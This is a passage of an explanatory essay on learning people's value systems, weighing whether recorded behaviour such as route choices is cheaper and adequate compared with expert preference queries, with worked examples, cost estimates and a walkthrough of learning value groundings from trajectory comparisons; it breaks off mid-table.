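# Learning Value Systems from Observed Behaviour Instead of Expert Preference Queries

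## Values, value systems and the two kinds of evidence about them

Value system learning is the problem of inferring, from evidence about a person, how much they care about each of several values. It arises whenever one AI system acts for many people. Users of a navigation app might all agree that a good trip is quick and burns little fuel, but want different routes because some care more about time and others more about fuel. An app that applies one fixed trade-off to everybody will serve some users badly, so it has to account for each user's own trade-off.

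Few people could state their value system in numbers, so researchers infer it, either from answers to questions of the form "which of these two is better?" or from what people do. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that uses both, and conjecture that records of people acting on their values are relatively easy to obtain. Judging that conjecture requires defining some terms, partly because "behaviour" covers evidence that varies widely in quality and in how hard it is to obtain.

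### A trip as a sequence of choices

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less.

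Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use route choice as their running example. An agent is the person or program making the choices, here a driver. A state is the situation the agent is in, here the stretch of road the driver is on. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here turning onto one of the connecting stretches at the junction ahead. A trajectory is a sequence of states and the agent's actions in them, here one whole trip. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each possible action. An observer usually has only trips, which show what the driver did at the junctions along the way, but her policy also covers junctions she has never reached.

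A reward function gives a numerical score to each state and action, and the theory assumes that the agent tries to maximise the total over time. On a road network, the natural rewards are negative numbers, such as minus the minutes or litres of fuel used, so the best trip is the one with the total closest to zero. The next state is also certain on a road network, since a car that turns left ends up on the left-hand road. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep probabilities in the general model anyway, partly so that it can represent social rules. An action that breaks a norm can lead to one state if somebody notices and punishes the violation, and to another if nobody does.

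### From values to a value system

In this literature, a value is a named consideration that guides choices, such as efficiency or sustainability. Ranking options by a value requires a grounding, meaning the functions that score how well an option or course of action serves each value in a given setting. In the route example, the efficiency score is negative travel time and the sustainability score is negative fuel consumption.

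Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that members of a society understand the values similarly enough for one grounding to represent them all. They concede that this assumption can fail. Fairness may mean balanced give and take to some people and an equal workload to others. If a system applies a single grounding to both groups, it will probably mistake a disagreement about what fairness means for one about how much fairness matters.

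What differs from person to person, on this picture, is the value system: the person's ranking of the options by all the values together. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, apply the same split between shared grounding and personal ranking to data on train travel choices. Both papers model the ranking with a weighted sum, one weight per value:

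total score = (weight 1 × score on value 1) + (weight 2 × score on value 2) + …

The 2026 paper illustrates this with two routes between the same two places. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre. Route 2 takes the highway, which is slightly slower but uses much less fuel. The last column of the table adds a second traveller to the original example.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, weights 2 and 1 | Total, weights 3 and 1 |
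|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city centre) | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −7.4 |
| Route 2 (highway) | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −7.5 |

The traveller with weights 2 and 1 values efficiency twice as much as sustainability, yet she prefers the highway, which is the less efficient route. It scores 0.3 lower on efficiency, which her weighting doubles to 0.6, but 0.8 higher on sustainability. An observer who saw her take the highway would be wrong to conclude that she puts sustainability first. The traveller with weights 3 and 1 agrees with her about how fast each route is and how much fuel it uses, but takes the city centre.

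Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. Weights of 2 and 1 order the routes the same way as 2/3 and 1/3, and weights are commonly scaled to sum to 1. The weights also depend on the units of the scores. Multiplying the efficiency scores by ten, as a switch to a finer unit of time might do, changes the totals under weights of 2 and 1 to −38 for route 1 and −43.2 for route 2, which reverses the preference. The statement "efficiency matters twice as much" therefore has no meaning until the grounding is fixed.

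Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a trip's score on a value is the sum of the scores of its parts, which lets them get from whole trips to single turnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that route 2 has three stretches, which score −0.5, −1.0 and −0.6 on efficiency and −0.4, −0.5 and −0.3 on sustainability, and that a person gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. Adding first gives −2.1 and −1.2 for the trip, and weighting those totals gives −5.4. Weighting each stretch first gives −1.4, −2.5 and −1.5, which also add up to −5.4. Because the order makes no difference, a person's weights combine the separate value scores into one ordinary reward function, and existing methods for learning reward functions apply to it.

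The weighted sum is convenient, but it restricts the preferences a model can represent, because a big enough gain on one positively weighted value always makes up for a loss on another. A driver might sensibly refuse any route above a certain fuel limit and take the fastest of the rest, but no fixed pair of weights reproduces that rule on every set of routes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues themselves raise another case that fixed weights can't describe, a driver who generally favours efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. Their model also rules out negative weights, so it can't represent someone who wants a value set back. It makes the strong assumption that people choose primarily by their values and use other needs and goals only to break ties. The advantage of the weighted sum is that a person can read and dispute the result, which would be much harder with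 a neural network in place of the weights.

### Preference queries and demonstrations

A preference query asks a person which of two options is better, either overall ("which route would you rather take?") or with regard to one value ("which route is more sustainable?"). The 2025 paper keeps the two kinds of answer in separate datasets because answers about a single value are evidence about the grounding, while overall answers are evidence about the person's weights. The paper records each answer as 1 if the person prefers the first option, 0 if they prefer the second, and 0.5 for a tie.

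A demonstration is a trajectory that a researcher uses as evidence of what the agent who produced it wants. The literature uses the word for two quite different things. *Recorded behaviour* consists of demonstrations that somebody observed but that would have happened anyway. A *requested demonstration* is one that a person produced for training because someone asked or paid them to.

Recorded behaviour can exist in enormous amounts. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a team fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The model had 360 million parameters, so a traveller could not check them as they could a pair of named weights. Arora and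 Doshi point to a public dataset of cars merging onto freeways, from which one could learn how drivers trade speed against safety. Other demonstrations are made on request. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe demonstration as a procedure where a human "is asked to demonstrate the optimal behavior." Requested demonstrations take up the demonstrator's time, much as a query does, so the conjecture about easily obtained behaviour is about recordings.

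The distinction would matter even if both kinds of evidence took no effort to collect, because people act differently when they know that someone is learning from them. *Showing versus doing* reports two experiments in which participants systematically changed their behaviour when they were teaching a task rather than just performing it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a simulated example that shows why. A robot watches a demonstrator move around a grid to learn which squares are rewarding. An expert who just pursues the reward heads for the best square, and the robot learns where that square is and little else. A demonstrator who wants to teach gives up some reward to pass through another rewarding area as well, and the robot gets a better estimate of the whole map. The paper proves that expert behaviour is in general not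 the best way to teach, even when the learner expects to see an expert.

An experiment that uses requested demonstrations may well overstate how well values can be learned from recorded behaviour. *Showing versus doing* supports this directly, since standard learning algorithms did better on deliberately instructive demonstrations than on ordinary behaviour. When it is unclear whether people were teaching, it is safer to assume that they were not, because *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot which mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching always does worse than one which mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour.

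### The noisy choice model

Neither kind of evidence is clean. People give inconsistent answers, and the traveller who prefers the highway will some mornings take the city centre. To learn from such data one needs a model of how often a person picks the option with the lower score. The usual choice makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × score), so that

P(option) = exp(β × its score) ÷ the sum of exp(β × score) over all available options.

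The rationality parameter β describes how reliably an agent picks the highest-scoring option. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to pick any option. As β grows, the probability of picking the highest-scoring option approaches 1.

With two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator gives

P(route 2 over route 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (score of route 2 − score of route 1))).

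This is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published on paired comparisons in 1952. The scores affect the probability only through their difference. For the traveller with weights 2 and 1, the difference is 0.2, so she chooses route 2 about 55 percent of the time when β = 1 and 88 percent of the time when β = 10.

Rescaling the weights doesn't change the ranking, but it does change the choice probabilities. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the difference shrinks to about 0.067 and the probability drops to 52 percent, unless β rises from 1 to 3 to compensate. Because β can offset the overall size of the weights in this way, choices alone aren't enough to determine both. Fixing the sum of the weights at 1 removes this ambiguity by convention.

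Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula covers both kinds of evidence, but with different sets of options. In a preference query the person chooses between two options, while in a demonstration she implicitly chooses among all the trajectories she could have produced. Adding a third route with a total of −5.5 to the example lowers the chance of seeing route 2 from 55 to about 37 percent, though nothing about the traveller has changed. The researcher sets the options in a query but has to guess them for a recorded trip, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, if a driver has never heard of the highway route, the fact that she didn't take it is no evidence of how much she cares about fuel.

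The formula predates its use in machine learning. Rawat and Rust trace it to the logit model in economics, which Daniel McFadden applied to single choices in 1973 and Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. Economists assume that the person always takes the best option, but that the scores include a component she can see and the observer can't, so her choices look random only to the observer. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula for a person who settles for a good enough option. The two accounts give identical probabilities, so we can't tell from choice data alone which is right, but they differ on whether the traveller made a mistake on the mornings when she took the city centre.

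*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges that the model has critics. Using it well also depends on choosing a sensible β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is especially harmful. That makes sense, because a learner that believes people rarely make mistakes will treat each mistake as strong evidence about what they want.

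### Inverse reinforcement learning

Learning weights from trajectories is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal or nearly so. Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998 and, according to Arora and Doshi, suggested it as a way to model human and animal behaviour. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and offers three algorithms for finding one. A great many functions meet this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which no action is worse than any other.

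If a bridge closes, the driver's weights would still rank the remaining routes, but a program trained to copy the driver's turns would be of little use. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general point that a reward function transfers to a changed environment better than a policy does. Learning a value system is also a smaller problem than learning a general reward function, which requires a score for every state and action. Once the grounding is known, only the weights need to be learned, and for the traveller with two routes they reduce to a single ratio.

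## The argument that observed behaviour is cheaper than asking experts

The case for learning from behaviour is mostly that the data are easier to collect. In the conclusions to their 2026 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues praise preference comparisons as a way to learn what a value means in a given setting, but say that training data will be limited outside a simulation because collecting them takes interaction with human experts. They are more hopeful about the trajectories from which their method learns a person's weights, and "conjecture" that in the real world such datasets are "relatively easy to obtain", since one can observe the optimal behaviour of agents guided by their value systems.

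Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Preference queries use up experts' time, so the datasets stay small.
2. People act on their values anyway, and somebody can record what they do at little extra cost.
3. What people do is close to optimal for their value systems.
4. Behaviour of that kind determines a value system well enough for the purpose.

If all four hold, recorded behaviour is a cheaper source of evidence about value systems than expert queries, and an adequate one.

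Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues offer the ease of collecting behaviour data only as a conjecture, and they measure no collection costs. Both of their test environments are simulations. To learn the weights, they gave the algorithm each simulated agent's exact policy instead of a sample of its trips, so the results can't show how many recorded trips would be enough. Their main aim for future work is to find a real-world domain with enough suitable data. This suggests that suitable recordings are harder to find than the conjecture implies, though it doesn't refute the conjecture.

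They also apply the conjecture only to a person's weights. Under the 2026 method, experts still have to compare trajectories with regard to each value to supply the grounding, however easy behaviour is to record. The simulations used 10,000 such comparisons for a firefighting task and 7,000 for a road network. Recorded trips could replace only the questions about how each driver trades time against fuel, which no outside expert can answer for her. The general argument therefore conflates grounding, which takes most of the experts' time, with learning the weights, where recorded behaviour might save effort.

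Published prices and timings are relevant to the two premises about cost, but they cannot settle whether people act close to optimally or whether optimal behaviour uniquely determines the weights.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists compared these two kinds of evidence long before computer scientists did. Those in the revealed preference tradition, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, infer what people want from what they choose when real money or time is at stake. Those who use stated preference methods rely on survey answers about options that may not exist. Transport researchers use both, and cost is only one of their reasons. A survey can ask about a railway line that hasn't been built. It can also ask people to choose between a fast route that burns a lot of fuel and a slow one that burns little, even in a city where the fastest routes also burn the least fuel. But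 respondents who pick the slower route don't have to spend the extra time driving it, so their answers may not match what they would do on the road.

So far, the real human data in this line of work are stated preferences. In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues analysed a Swiss dataset in which 388 people each chose nine times between two train routes, described by travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. Nobody recorded which trains they actually took. The 3,492 answers already existed, so reusing them cost the value-learning researchers very little, which shows that existing survey answers can be as cheap to use as existing recordings of behaviour.

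Stuart Russell established the idea of learning human preferences from behaviour in AI safety. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues summarise his principles for value-aligned machines as requiring that a machine maximise the realisation of human preferences and be able to learn those preferences from human behaviour. This leaves open whether observing behaviour takes less time or money than asking experts. Answering a question is also behaviour, so a machine that learned only from answers could arguably satisfy the requirement to learn from behaviour.

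The closest precursor on cost is Wu and Lin (2018), *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which proposes a method for giving a robot ordinary good manners. Their example is a supermarket shopping robot. Its developer can write a reward for finding items and paying at the checkout, but can't list every situation in which a decent shopper would stop to help a lost child or report a wet floor. Inverse reinforcement learning could learn such habits from human shoppers, but Wu and Lin object that it is costly to gather a lot of data from people pursuing exactly the robot's goal. If the developer records only a few people to save money, the data may reflect those people's biases. Wu and Lin think general data, such as recordings of people shopping or wandering around any commercial district, are much easier to gather.

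Their method, which they call ethics shaping, splits the work accordingly. The developer writes a reward for the task, and general recordings supply the manners. The program first turns the recordings into a "human policy", which gives the probability that an action is the right one in a given state:

P(action) is proportional to C^Δ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

Here Δ is the number of times people took the action in that state, minus the average count over all the actions available there. C is the confidence placed in a single recording, which Wu and Lin set to 0.95. With two possible actions and one recording, the action the person took gets a probability of 0.95. Each further recording of the same action multiplies the odds in its favour by 19, so its probability is close to 1 after a few recordings.

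The robot then learns its task by trial and error while the program adjusts its reward. The program lowers the reward if the robot is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, and raises it if the robot is less likely than people to take an action that people nearly always take. The size of the adjustment depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In all other cases the reward stays as the developer wrote it.

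Wu and Lin tested this in three small simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk from the opposite corner. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying, but the developer's reward doesn't depend on them. A considerate robot would comfort the crying babies and avoid running over the others. It could do so without taking much longer, since there are 48,620 routes of the minimum length, 18 steps. With ethics shaping, the robot comforted more crying babies, ran over fewer of the others, and learned the route about as fast as without it. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it planned ahead while they reacted only to babies in the next square.

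The other two simulations involve driving. In one, the car learned to hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in its collisions with other cars. In the other, it picked up many more elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, but earned slightly less driving reward.

These results show that the learning method works when suitable data exist. But Wu and Lin generated all of the "human" behaviour themselves, so the claim that general data are easy to gather remains an assumption, though a plausible one. In the milk task, for example, the people are random walkers who follow the two rules about babies with probability 0.95.

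It also supports the 2026 conjecture less than it first seems to. Wu and Lin can use recordings of strangers because they want only the norms that nearly everybody follows. If half of the people in a given state turn left and half turn right, the program normally gives neither a bonus nor a penalty. The method therefore ignores the choices on which people differ, which are the ones that would reveal different value systems. To learn one driver's weights, a researcher needs records of that driver's own trips, in a setting where her options and destination are known. Those records are much closer to the goal-directed data that Wu and Lin call costly.

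### What answers cost

Studies that learn rewards from real people's answers often use few of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a program simulated robot tasks with about 700 human comparisons of short clips, and Atari games with 5,500. The numbers in robotics have not grown much since. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of robot videos for each of two tasks, giving 500 comparisons per task. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research of this kind avoids the cost of human preferences by having a program that knows the true reward answer the queries. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that when robots collaborate with people, more feedback improves the training but takes more effort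 from the human partner, so developers try to use as little as possible.

Value system learning can need more answers than that. Shortly after a journal accepted the paper with the conjecture, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) went back to queries for both the grounding and the weights in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They call learning values from behaviour traces "risky" because the learned rewards may identify the best behaviour but fail to rank the rest. In their simulations, each agent supplies 200 comparisons for each value and another 200 overall. With three values, that is 800 comparisons, half of them for training, and the agents answer further queries while the algorithm learns. Collecting this many answers from real people would cost money.

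How long a real person needs for each comparison depends mostly on how much they have to take in. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants compared paintings. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators judged replies in a conversation. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, answered questions about buying and selling for *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026). The annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) had to read two long answers to a deliberately hard question before choosing. The last column of the table multiplies the time per comparison by 10,000, the number of comparisons in the firefighting simulation.

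| Task | Source | Time per judgement | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* | 10.7 seconds | 30 hours |
| Replies in a conversation | *PERSONAJUDGE* | 56 to 57 seconds | about 157 hours |
| Market questions | *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* | 78 seconds | 218 hours |
| Two long answers | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | 419 seconds | 1,164 hours |

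The burden of asking questions depends heavily on how many each person has to answer. At these speeds, the 400 training comparisons from one agent in the three-value simulation would take a real person between 70 minutes and 47 hours. Few users of a navigation app would spend even 70 minutes answering questions. By contrast, the nine questions that each Swiss traveller answered would take less than two minutes at the speed of the painting comparisons and about eight and a half minutes at the speed of the conversation judgements.

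Answers that require no special knowledge are fairly cheap. The Mechanical Turk workers received $1.45 for 20 questions, or about 7 cents each. That figure is too low, because the researchers expected the survey to take ten minutes and it took 26 on average, which cut the effective wage from $8.70 to $3.33 an hour. At the intended wage, each answer would have cost 19 cents. Discarded answers raise the price further. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers cost 41 cents per label, but the researchers also had to pay workers whose answers were unreliable, so each usable label cost 93 cents. At 19 to 93 cents each, 10,000 comparisons would cost between $1,900 and $9,300. A research group can usually afford that, but it would have to pay again for each new setting.

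Experts' time is a tighter constraint. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) used expert comparisons of 50 paintings in each of several categories. Comparing every pair would have taken 1,225 judgements per category, so the study used 612 to keep the workload manageable. This illustrates the first premise, but the cut may have done little harm. In a check using an AI model's judgements in place of the experts', a random half of the pairs gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.986.

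Preference queries also may not often need an expert to answer them. According to *CRED* (2026), preference learning lets non-experts teach a robot in complex domains, whereas inverse reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Someone who can't steer a legged robot over rough ground may still be able to tell which of two walks looks safer. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) likewise treat preference queries as the "low-effort channel". When a robot's teaching data leave some feature of the task unclear, the existing remedy is to ask for more teaching from a person who has already struggled to convey that feature. Merker and colleagues have the robot ask questions about the feature instead. So requested demonstrations may well take more effort than answers.

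Two recent datasets suggest that answers are less scarce than the premise implies. For *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people from diverse backgrounds, some with disabilities, made 42,235 comparisons of images of public space, about 2,300 each. They judged the images criterion by criterion, much as an expert would for a grounding. They worked in five two-week batches, and each comparison covered three of the six criteria because judging all six at once tired people out.

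Answers can also be a by-product of ordinary use, as trips are. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) draws on Arena, a website where people give the same request to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better result. The researchers collected 6,858 votes on web pages from these users without hiring experts, and kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes trying the pages.

Together, the figures support the first premise where the options take a long time to study or the judgement requires expertise, but not where ordinary people answer a few short questions about their own trade-offs.

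### Language models as labellers

The strongest objection to the premise is that language models can do the labelling instead of people. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled preference pairs under nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, with up to eight worked examples. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid people 8.3 cents for each label on whether a TikTok comment was hate speech. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Comparing two trajectories takes more text than classifying a comment, but the model would still be cheaper at twenty times the price.

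Labels for separate values, which a grounding needs, also exist in large numbers. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) started from 66 values in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models. From six public preference datasets, they extracted pairs in which one response was clearly closer to a given value than the other. They found 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, 196,000 in all, and dropped the other 17 because the public data contained too few examples. A language model then scored how well the actions of models trained on these pairs fitted each value, and neither the labelling nor the evaluation used a panel of experts.

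Expert time may therefore no longer be what keeps datasets for the grounding small. This weakens the cost argument, though oddly for the part of the method where Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons anyway. If a language model can supply those comparisons, the 2026 method becomes much cheaper as a whole, but the saving doesn't come from observing behaviour.

One objection is that a model's labels reflect how the model applies a value. This hardly matters for a value such as low fuel use, because which route burns less is a matter of fact. It matters more for fairness, because people in a society may understand the word differently from how the model applies it, or may disagree among themselves. A research team can check for this by having people label a sample and comparing their labels with the model's, which costs far less than having people label everything.

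The reply is even stronger for the weights. A language model can judge which of two routes is more sustainable, but how a driver trades off sustainability against speed is particular to her. Without information about the driver, the model can only apply some general trade-off when asked which route is better overall, and a navigation app that relied on it would again treat every user alike. To predict her answers, the model needs evidence about her that somebody has to collect.

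*PERSONAJUDGE*, which aimed to make language models imitate the judgements of individual evaluators, gives an idea of how long such evidence takes to collect. In each dataset, 21 evaluators judged 100 items each. The researchers collected each person's verdicts, a log of how the person used the interface while deciding, and a spoken explanation given afterwards. A verdict took just under a minute and an explanation about five minutes per item. The log took no extra time, because the software recorded it in the background. The explanations did most to make the imitation accurate, and the log did least. This shows that evidence that takes no extra time to collect can be less useful than evidence that takes minutes. The comparison with observed driving is limited, though, because a driver's trips involve real choices with real consequences, unlike clicks and pauses on a rating page.

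### What recordings cost

The premise that observed behaviour costs little extra holds only for an organisation that already has the means to record it, which may not be the one that wants to learn people's values. Google could learn from its users' trips because people were already using its map for their own purposes. A university group without an app has to recruit drivers and fit trackers, or persuade a company to share its data.

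Consent and privacy requirements also make observed behaviour harder to use. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that in some domains both trajectories and preference data could count as sensitive and would need privacy guarantees. Trajectories are often more sensitive. A month of car trips shows where someone lives, works and sees a doctor, while an answer about two hypothetical routes reveals little beyond the preference. The usual safeguards also interfere with learning. A company can protect drivers by removing their identities and unlinking their trips, but a researcher who wants to learn one driver's weights has to know which trips were hers. Asking for her consent also tells her that she is being observed, which may change how she drives.

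A recorded trip doesn't include the alternatives, so the researcher must also reconstruct them. The algorithm for learning weights computes what a driver with some candidate weights would do, compares that with what the real driver did, and adjusts the weights. This requires a model of the environment. For roads, the model is a map of which segments connect, which is easy to get. For the firefighting task, someone had to write out how each of five actions changes the fire, the occupants and the firefighter's health across 400 states. Doing the same for a real fire would be a research project in its own right.

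Someone also has to measure how well each option served each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai, and calculated each segment's fuel use, travel time and discomfort by multiplying its length by a fixed rate for its type of road. The rate for time is 66.67 per unit of length on a residential street and 14.29 on a primary road, whatever the hour or the traffic. Fixed rates do no harm in the simulation, because the simulated drivers choose by the same numbers. But a real driver may take a residential street to save time because she knows it is empty at six in the morning. The program rates that street as slow, so it infers that she cares little about time. Avoiding such mistakes requires traffic data for the hour of each trip, including for the roads the driver didn't take.

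Most of these costs are fixed. A company pays once for the map, the measurements and the legal work, and each additional driver then costs little. The cost of asking questions, however, grows with every person and every answer. Which method is cheaper therefore depends on how many people the system serves and how many questions each must answer. Suppose recording costs $50,000 to set up (an invented figure) and nothing to run. If nine answers at 19 cents each are enough to learn a person's weights, questions cost about $1.70 per person, and recording is cheaper only beyond about 29,000 people. If each person must give 400 answers, questions cost about $76 per person and the threshold falls to about 660 people. A navigation company with millions of users is far above both thresholds and has probably paid for most of the recording already. A hospital that wants to learn how 40 nurses weigh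 their patients' safety against their comfort is far below both, and would do better to ask them.

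## Learning what each value means, which still takes comparisons

The 2026 method gets the grounding from expert comparisons, but an earlier paper from the same group did not use them. In *Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues (2025) learned both the groundings and the value systems from observed route choices, and reported that the learned value systems were coherent with those choices.

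One difficulty with that approach is finding suitable behaviour to observe. To learn from trips what efficiency means, an algorithm needs trips that are the best possible for efficiency, made by drivers who ignore fuel and comfort. Most drivers care about several things at once, so ordinary recordings rarely contain such trips, and they don't label the ones they do contain. A note in the route-choice paper suggests that researchers could identify single-value behaviour by asking the agents, but this brings back some of the questions that observation was supposed to replace. The paper avoided the problem by using simulated drivers to generate trips between 100 pairs of origins and destinations taken from real routes.

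### What the best choice leaves out

Even a perfect record of behaviour guided by a single value would not fully show how that value ranks actions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of one state with three actions, a, b and c, and an agent who always picks a because it serves some value best. An observer can infer that a scores higher than b and c, but not how b and c compare. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 for a, b and c fit the record as well as scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.9.

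This matters once the scores go into a weighted sum, although it would do no harm if nobody cared about any other value and a stayed available. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the correct scores for a, b and c are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and that on another value a scores 0 while b and c both score 0.5. For a person who gives each value a weight of 1, the totals are 1.0 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.6 for c, so b is the best option overall even though it is second-best on the original value. An algorithm that had learned scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.9 would compute totals of 0.6 for b and 1.4 for c, and would recommend c, her worst option.

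The grounding has to include how far apart the options are on each value, as well as their order. In the earlier route example, the traveller with weights 2 and 1 takes the highway because the city centre's lead on efficiency is only 0.3. If the lead were 0.5, she would drive through the city centre instead. A driver who cared only about efficiency would drive through the city centre in both cases, so we can't learn from his trips whether the lead is 0.3 or 0.5.

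Real behaviour is usually more informative than the three-action example. An agent who follows the noisy choice model will sometimes pick b or c, and will pick the higher-scoring of the two more often. A driver whose usual road is closed reveals her second choice. But poor options are still rare in records of real behaviour, so an algorithm has little data to score them with.

### Comparing trajectories one value at a time

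Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore adapted the method that Christiano and colleagues had used to train programs from human comparisons. An expert looks at two trajectories, τ and τ′, and judges them on a single value. The answer is a number y between 0 and 1 that expresses how much better τ serves the value:

y = exp(A(τ)) ÷ (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

Here A(τ) is the trajectory's true total on that value. An answer of 0.5 means the two are equally good, and an answer close to 1 means τ is much better. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, but y measures the strength of a preference instead of the probability of a choice. In the route example, y for the city centre against the highway is 0.574 on efficiency and 0.310 on sustainability. The gap between the totals can be recovered from y as log(y ÷ (1 − y)), which gives 0.3 for efficiency and −0.8 for sustainability.

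The algorithm then fits a neural network to the answers for one value:

1. The network scores every state and action in both trajectories from their observable features, and the algorithm adds up the scores for each trajectory.
2. The algorithm puts the two totals into the formula above to get a predicted answer, p.
3. It measures the mismatch with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the average of y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) over the pairs. For each pair, this is smallest when p equals y.
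4. It changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and goes on to the next batch of pairs.

The whole procedure runs again for each further value, with separate answers.

The size of each correction depends on p − y. If the network initially scores the two routes as equally efficient, p is 0.5 and y is 0.574, so the algorithm raises the city centre's score relative to the highway's. It stops when the gap between the scores reaches 0.3. If the expert had said only that the city centre is more efficient, y would be 1, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew past 0.3. This is why the method uses degrees of preference.

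Experts don't think in numbers like 0.574, however. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale and using the ratings in place of the true totals. Ratings of 4 and 3, for example, give y = 0.731. This assumes that the step from 1 to 2 on the scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If people spread their ratings for one value too widely but evenly, the weights the algorithm learns afterwards can compensate, but they can't correct for uneven steps.

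Another suggestion is to pool the simpler answers of many people, most obviously by setting y to the share who prefer τ. But this measures agreement rather than the size of the gap. If everyone can see that one route is two minutes faster, y will be 1 even though two minutes hardly matter.

### How much the comparisons determine

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about what such answers can establish. The starting point is that exact answers fix a trajectory's score up to a constant. If the network is able to represent the true scores R, and training reaches the lowest possible loss, then the learned scores R̂ satisfy

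R̂(τ) = R(τ) + C

for every trajectory in the data, with the same constant C throughout. The reason is that p then equals y for every pair, so every learned gap equals the true gap. The proof also requires a chain of comparisons to connect all the trajectories. If experts compared routes 1 and 2, and routes 3 and 4, but never a route from one pair with a route from the other, each pair could have its own constant. The algorithm would then have no basis for ranking route 1 against route 3.

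The next proposition shows that the constants do no harm. Write **R** for the list of true scores on all the values, and **R̂** for the learned list. If

**R**(τ) = b × **R̂**(τ) + **K**,

where b is a positive number and **K** contains one constant per value, then the true and learned groundings rank the trajectories identically under every linear weighting. Suppose that the learned efficiency scores are all 5 too high and the learned sustainability scores all 3 too low. For the traveller with weights 2 and 1, every route's total rises by 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. The city centre goes from −5.6 to 1.4 and the highway from −5.4 to 1.6, so the highway still wins by 0.2. The number b has to be the same for every value, because stretching only the efficiency scores can reverse a ranking, as the earlier example with a change of units showed.

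Both results cover only trajectories that appear in the data. This is a serious restriction, because a city has far more possible routes than anyone could compare. The remaining proposition removes the restriction in the special case where the score is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of p features. Exact comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories then determine the weights, and therefore the score of every possible trajectory.

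A small invented case shows how this works with p = 2. Let the efficiency score be θ₁ for each kilometre of main road plus θ₂ for each kilometre of side street, with true values of −0.1 and −0.3. The expert compares three trips:

| Trip | Main road (km) | Side street (km) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −0.7 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −0.8 |
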